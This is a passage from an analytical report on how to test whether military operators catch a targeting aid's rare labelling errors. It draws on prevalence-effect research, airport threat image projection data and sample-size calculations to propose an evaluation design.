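| Wrong "friendly" labels | 45% | 11% |

In the field, a trainee perfectly calibrated to this simulator would reject "enemy" labels too rarely and "friendly" labels too often. Warning the trainee that real failures are rarer than simulated ones would fix the error with "friendly" labels but worsen the one with "enemy" labels. Evaluators who report a single failure rate for the aid, rather than one for each label, will miss both problems.

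Few experiments have given people an aid while varying how rare the targets are. Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett did so in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, using a task that required quick judgments. The aid improved participants' sensitivity, but they worked less efficiently with it than without it, and the results depended heavily on which display they had used first. Kneeland and colleagues suggest that aids could offset some of the harm from rare targets. Reviewing the paper, the psychologist Jason McCarley cautioned that when targets are rare enough, most alerts from even a highly sensitive alarm may be false, which would reduce its value.

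Research on breast screening shows that an aid can reduce some errors and cause others. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) had people search mammograms for rare cancers with software that marked suspicious areas. Correct marks reduced misses, but wrong marks increased both misses and false alarms, and people were more likely to misjudge a mass outside the marked area. When participants searched for a range of masses, adding the software removed the prevalence effect.

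A drone operator with a good aid might likewise find rare launchers more reliably than one without it, yet be more likely to overlook a launcher the aid fails to mark. A test would show only the benefit if it counted all the launchers found, and only the danger if it counted just those the aid had missed.

### Criterion, sensitivity or attention

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare things. The cause affects how an evaluator should interpret a falling detection rate, because a stricter criterion can be a sensible response to rarity, while a loss of sensitivity or attention usually isn't.

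The criterion explanation has the most evidence. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, and the shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity did not change reliably, and professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, since small studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

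Feedback after every trial made the shift larger by about one standard deviation. Caruso and colleagues suggest that being told "correct" after each empty display teaches people that targets are scarce. They warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in jobs without such feedback, which include most targeting.

That counts against the earlier table, in which an operator who gets no feedback becomes steadily more lenient with the aid and moves towards accepting everything. People without feedback tend to shift less, and in some classification tasks they even shift the other way, calling more things targets as real ones become scarce. An operator who gets no feedback might therefore stay too suspicious for a long time. An instructor's feedback in the simulator could also make this more likely. In earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, a short burst of frequent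 targets with feedback left people readier to report targets later, when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

Some misses may be slips in responding. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that people respond faster when targets are rare and can readily correct many of the resulting misses if the task allows it. An operator who accepts forty labels in a row may similarly press "accept" on the forty-first before registering what is on the screen. But when Van Wert and colleagues also let people correct their answers in a 2009 study, people still often missed some kinds of rare target. Madhavan and colleagues suggest that slips explain many misses in simple searches and that the criterion matters more in complex ones. In their task, people clicked only when they saw a target, so habitual clicking could not have caused a miss.

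Other researchers emphasise where people look. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each display as targets become rarer. In the near-perfect automation experiment, too, participants who caught the failures had looked longer at the centre feed. Giving up early less obviously explains misses in live video, where the picture keeps moving and there is no single moment to stop searching. For such searches, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the misses to how strongly an item must register before people respond to it.

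Signal-detection scores alone can't identify the cause because accepting some labels unread distorts both d′ and the criterion, as with the inconsistent operator described earlier. If the operator with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0 starts checking only every other label, d′ seems to fall to about 1.2 and the criterion to rise to about 0.8. Records of which labels operators checked would show the real cause.

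The false override rate also helps distinguish a sensible adjustment from a loss of skill. An operator who catches 17 per cent of errors and rejects 0.2 per cent of correct labels still has a d′ of about 2, and has only started to require stronger evidence before overriding. If the operator catches the same 17 per cent but rejects 5 per cent of correct labels, d′ has fallen to about 0.7.

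## Designing a test at realistic failure rates

A realistic test with a good aid gives an evaluator few errors to score. If the aid is wrong 2 per cent of the time, 100 engagements (here, labels that an operator accepts or rejects) contain two errors on average. The chance that they contain none is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent, so about one trainee in eight would finish the test without encountering an error.

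A trainee who meets two errors and catches both has an observed detection rate of 100 per cent, but this is weak evidence of the true rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 16 to 100 per cent. The lower limit is about 16 per cent because a trainee with that true rate has a 2.5 per cent chance of catching both errors (0.158² = 0.025), which is the standard cut-off for the lower end of the interval.

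Suppose the evaluator wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an operator catches more than 80 per cent of the aid's errors. The operator must catch 14 in a row, because someone who catches exactly 80 per cent has a 5.5 per cent chance of catching 13 in a row (0.8¹³) and a 4.4 per cent chance of catching 14 (0.8¹⁴). If the aid errs 2 per cent of the time, meeting 14 errors takes about 700 engagements (14 ÷ 0.02), which is about two hours' work at ten seconds a label or 58 hours at five minutes a target.

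Most good operators would fail this test. An operator whose true catch rate is 90 per cent has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 14 errors in a row. Allowing one miss lengthens the test to 22 errors, or about 1,100 engagements, and raises that operator's chance of passing to only 34 per cent.

The 80 per cent mark also implies a judgement about how much worse it is to follow a wrong label than to reject a correct one. For an operator with a d′ of 2, catching 80 per cent of errors at a 2 per cent failure rate is the best policy only if following a wrong label is about 36 times as bad.

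The same 700 engagements include 686 correct labels, enough to measure the false override rate quite well. An operator who rejects 34 of them has a rate of 5 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 3.5 to 7 per cent.

### Ways around the shortage of errors

| Approach | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| One surprise error for each of many people | Whether a course helps people catch the first error | Which people are reliable |
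| Several failure rates and a fitted curve | How detection changes as errors become scarcer | Detection far below the lowest rate tested |
| A long session scored on checking | Whether people keep looking while the aid is right | Whether they take in what they see |
| A delayed test after a run of correct labels | Whether the effect of a course lasts | Why it faded, unless a control group also waited |
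| Known errors inserted into routine work | One person's performance over months | How that person performs without the insertions |

Pooling surprise errors is the cheapest approach. Bahner and colleagues used it when their aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

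Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the untrained and trained groups that would catch the error, and p̄ is their average. The constants give a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If 50 per cent of the untrained group and 80 per cent of the trained group would catch the error, n is 39. If the untrained share is 60 per cent and the trained share is still 80 per cent, n rises to 82.

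A surprise failure works only once per trainee, because it puts them on guard, and it doesn't work at all if earlier trainees have told them about it. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a similar problem with covert tests in which role players carried prohibited items through airport checkpoints. When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that local staff had struggled to keep the tests secret.

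Extrapolating from tests at higher failure rates gives results that depend heavily on the curve fitted. For an ideal operator with a d′ of 2 and equal costs, the criterion is 0 when half the labels are wrong and 1.10 when a tenth are. If the criterion changes linearly with the failure rate, it reaches 1.32 at 2 per cent, and the operator catches 38 per cent of errors. The signal-detection formula gives a criterion of 1.95, at which the operator catches 17 per cent. To choose between the curves, evaluators would need to test a group at close to 2 per cent, which would largely remove the need to extrapolate.

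Caruso and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship in visual search between the size of the criterion shift and the gap between the common and rare conditions. But most of the low rates in their data were between 2 and 5 per cent, and few were below 1 per cent. Extrapolating to an aid that is wrong once in 500 labels (0.2 per cent) would go beyond that evidence.

Trainees' checking can be measured on every label, so even a long session without errors is informative. The session needs to be long because performance can decline over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation-security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection rate fell by 2 per cent after ten minutes of heavy workload and then declined faster. The session should also keep trainees busy with other tasks. Bahner and colleagues had their students record a reading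 every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times.

Trainees may do worse on a delayed test because they forgot their training while away from the console or because a run of correct labels led them to relax. Evaluators should separate these effects, and could do so by giving half the trainees an error soon after they return and the other half an error only after several hundred correct labels. Sauer and colleagues waited one week, which is short compared with a posting.

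### Fictional threats at airports

Airports have inserted known test items into routine work for more than two decades, using Threat Image Projection (TIP). In cabin-baggage screening, the software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether it was fictional. The screener then examines the bag again without the added image if the threat was fictional, and otherwise staff inspect the bag. If the screener doesn't respond to a fictional threat in time, a message tells them they missed it.

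The system records each inserted threat as a hit or a miss. In the United States, according to GAO, airport security directors must review the results monthly and send screeners who score below a target to remedial training. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) keeps the target secret. TSA's records had large gaps, with almost 14 per cent of airports reporting no TIP results in 2013. The agency also did not analyse national trends.

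Airports typically insert fictional threats into the X-ray images of 1 to 4 per cent of bags, a practice called threat image projection (TIP). Real bombs are so rare that almost every bomb a screener sees is fictional. TIP is partly meant to make threats more frequent, which should counteract the prevalence effect. It therefore changes the performance it measures, because a screener's score measures how well they search when they expect a threat in every few dozen bags.

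Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million inserted threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The airport inserted threats into 2.9 per cent of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many threats a screener must see before the score is reliable, meaning that differences between screeners' scores mostly reflect real differences between screeners. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes k times as long:

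r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

In the first half-year, 93 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. By the formula, a reliability of 0.9 requires a test 3.86 times as long, or about 360 threats, close to the researchers' own figure of 357. By the last half-year, the number of threats needed had risen to 728, more than any screener had seen. Detection had improved so much that most scores were near the top, because screeners had either become more skilled or come to recognise the images.

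TIP scores predicted performance against real objects. In about 1,200 covert tests, screeners caught 79 per cent of the prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. The odds of catching an item were almost half again as high for a screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the difference between catching 79 and 85 per cent. But screeners caught a larger share of fictional threats than of real items, so a score of 90 per cent doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90 per cent of real threats.

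Some fictional threats are too easy to find because they look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search 600 TIP images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimate that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. The bias is small, and the airport could reduce it by adding fewer threats to trays of loose items, where artificial-looking images were most common.

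A more serious weakness is that cabin-baggage TIP doesn't measure false alarms properly. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied 333 cabin-baggage screeners and found that some almost never raised an alarm when there was no fictional threat, while one did so for 19 per cent of bags. A very suspicious screener can therefore earn a high score. These alarms can't all be counted as mistakes, because finding a real knife produces the same record.

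Hold-baggage screening can avoid this problem because screeners usually work out of sight of the passengers, so the software can show entirely fictional bags, including harmless ones. Hofer and Schwaninger also found far more consistent scores among 74 hold-baggage screeners, whose scores on odd and even days correlated at 0.70 after one month, compared with only 0.33 after seven months for cabin screeners. The hold-baggage images were harder, and each threat always appeared in the same place in the same bag. A targeting test should likewise use prepared scenes and include correct labels that look suspicious.

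### Inserting errors into targeting

Missing a fictional bomb at an airport does no direct harm, because there is no real bomb in the bag. Deliberately mislabeling a friendly aircraft as an enemy could get its crew killed, and mislabeling an enemy as friendly could let an attacker through. Adding a phantom aircraft would be closer to what airports do, but it would distract the operator from real aircraft, and other units that share the tactical picture might fire at it. Software could withdraw every test label before weapons release, but people could die if that software failed.

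Insertion could also teach operators the dangerous assumption that every suspicious label is either a test or correct. Buser and colleagues similarly warn that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once a message shows that the threat wasn't fictional.

Inserting errors would also change the failure rate. If an evaluator adds 30 wrong labels per 1,000 to an aid that already gets 20 wrong, the failure rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent. An operator with a d′ of 2 who weighs all mistakes equally and adapts perfectly to the new rate would then catch 32 per cent of errors instead of 17, and reject about four times as many correct labels. Inserting one error per 500 labels would barely change the rate, but an operator would have to judge 7,000 labels to see 14 inserted errors.

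Evaluators should therefore insert errors only where nobody can fire a weapon. They could replay recorded missions on the operators' usual consoles, disconnected from weapons, if someone has established what each object was. In live exercises with tracked aircraft and no live ammunition, evaluators know what each aircraft is, but these exercises tend to have far more targets per hour than real duty. Short simulator watches, scheduled into the duty roster over months, would come closest to how TIP accumulates evidence about each screener.

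The inserted errors should also resemble the aid's own. A mistake invented by a designer, such as a bus in plain view labelled "launcher", may be much easier to catch than the mistakes the aid makes in haze. It would be better to take errors from the aid's test records. The US Federal Aviation Administration planned a similar check on fictional threats for airport screening. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposed comparing screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on real and fictional threats.

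### Refresher bursts

Frequent errors may be more useful for keeping operators alert than for testing them. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues proposed interrupting long searches for rare targets with short bursts in which targets are common and people get feedback. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven remedies the group tried that increased detection of rare targets, though it also increased false alarms. The others included making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs.

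Wolfe and colleagues later tested newly trained airport screeners on five sets of X-ray images. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that screeners found more of the threats in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Because the fourth set came late, practice may explain part of the gain.

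Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, repeated the 2007 idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The target appeared in 10 per cent of 250 ordinary trials. Some students also had a burst of 50 trials, half of them with a target, while others had 50 extra target trials scattered through the session. Both methods raised detection in the ordinary trials, and the gains did not differ significantly. False alarms stayed very rare, but the task was so easy that an increase was unlikely to show up.

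In their later experiments, students searched for both a T and an O. When the extra trials contained only one of these targets, students got no better at detecting the other. Eye tracking suggested that the extra trials made students more likely to look at objects resembling the targets they had been shown most often. A refresher for operators, like the original course, should therefore include every kind of error the aid makes.

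Feedback helped but was not essential. Even without it, extra trials improved detection of the target that appeared in most of them, so Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to people expecting more targets. If so, a refresher mostly changes how often operators expect the aid to be wrong. That could help an operator who has begun to accept every label, but it could harm the performance of one who already rejects too many.

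*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that catch trials, which are test cases slipped into ordinary work, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Catch trials can still be useful, since a second reader is expensive, but a ministry with spare operators might do better to have two of them judge each doubtful label.

None of these experiments involved an aid. A trial with operators should count false overrides before and after each refresher. It should also keep refreshers well away from any test of the original course, so that the test doesn't measure the refresher's effects instead.

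### A full design

The following design could show whether a simulator course improves operators' reliance at a 2 per cent failure rate. It assigns 80 operators at random to two equal groups.

| Stage | Course group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Identify aircraft alone, then with an aid that makes no errors | Same |
| Training | Practise with an aid that is wrong 30 per cent of the time | Identify aircraft without the aid for the same number of hours |
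| Interval | One month without practice | Same |
| Test | Judge 400 labels, of which 8 are wrong | Same |

The aid makes no errors during the baseline, because even one error could train the control group. The baseline still measures each operator's own skill, checking of the aid and trust in it. The control group practises without the aid, because hours with an aid that never errs might make the group complacent, which would make the course look more effective than it is. Operators in the control group can take the course after the test.

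Evaluators don't tell operators that the failure rate has changed. The first wrong label comes after at least 150 correct ones, and its position and type vary so that operators can't warn one another. Announcing the change would test how operators respond to instructions rather than to experience. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that people's expectations about how common targets are affect search differently depending on whether they come from experience or instructions. If commanders intend to tell operators the field failure rate, evaluators should test another pair of groups who have been told it.

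Before the test, the commander states how bad each mistake is, for example that following a wrong label is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one. Suppose 32 of the 40 people in the course group catch their first error, compared with 20 of the 40 controls. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 10 to 50.

The course group also rejects 3 per cent of correct labels, compared with 1 per cent for the control group. If the detection rates hold for all eight errors, the course leads each operator to catch 2.4 more errors and reject about eight more correct labels. The course is worthwhile if following a wrong label is more than about 3.3 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, so it succeeds by the commander's standard but would have failed if the commander had weighed the two mistakes equally.

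Evaluators should report the first error separately, because only that one is a surprise. Each person's eight errors give less than eight times the information of one, since someone who catches or misses one error tends to do the same with others. If results from the same person correlate at 0.2, the 320 errors in each group give about as much information as 320 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.2) ≈ 133 independent ones.

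Evaluators should report checking and trust separately, since either can change without the other. If detection and false overrides both rise but checking doesn't, the course has probably just made people more suspicious of the aid.

### Whether the course works and whether a person is ready

Those results would be good evidence for the course but poor evidence about any one of the 40 people who took it. A first-error detection rate of 80 per cent could mean that everyone has an 80 per cent chance of catching an error, or that 32 people always catch them and eight never do. Testing each person with one surprise error can't distinguish these cases, and in the second a commander would want to identify the eight and keep them off the console.

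Decisions about individuals require much more data. Buser and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.7 as enough for comparing groups, but when a score has consequences for the person, they cite a minimum of 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Averaged over the four years, reaching 0.8 took 214 inserted threats and reaching 0.9 took 481. If the same numbers applied to an aid that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, an operator would have to judge about 10,700 labels to reach 0.8 or 24,000 to reach 0.9, which would take 30 or 67 hours at ten seconds per label. The true numbers depend on how much operators differ. Reliability also reflects only how well a score distinguishes operators from one another, so a score could be highly reliable even if all of them were unfit.

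A practical certificate would have to combine several kinds of evidence. A short test with many errors can show whether an operator is able to recognise the aid's mistakes, and long sessions can show whether they keep checking when it is nearly always right. Errors inserted into exercises over several months can gradually give a more precise estimate of how many they catch. An operator who does badly on any of these needs more training, but one who does well on all of them may still miss the next rare error.

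The TSA already assesses its screeners and its courses separately. Screeners must pass an annual proficiency review to keep their jobs, while courses are evaluated at four levels: trainees' reactions, what they learned, how they behave at work and whether the organisation performs better. GAO found that in 2015 the agency surveyed reactions to a few important courses, aiming for 90 per cent of trainees to agree with favourable statements, but did not measure any course's effect on the organisation's results. A defence ministry could easily make the same choice, since surveys are cheap and trainees often enjoy simulators.

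Neither the Political Declaration nor the US Defense Department's goal of "warfighter trust" sets a passing score for operators. To set a usable standard, guidance on testing AI-enabled systems, in the United States or elsewhere, would have to specify how to measure reliance, the aid's failure rate during the test and the minimum acceptable score. It would also have to limit false overrides, or operators could pass by rejecting every label.
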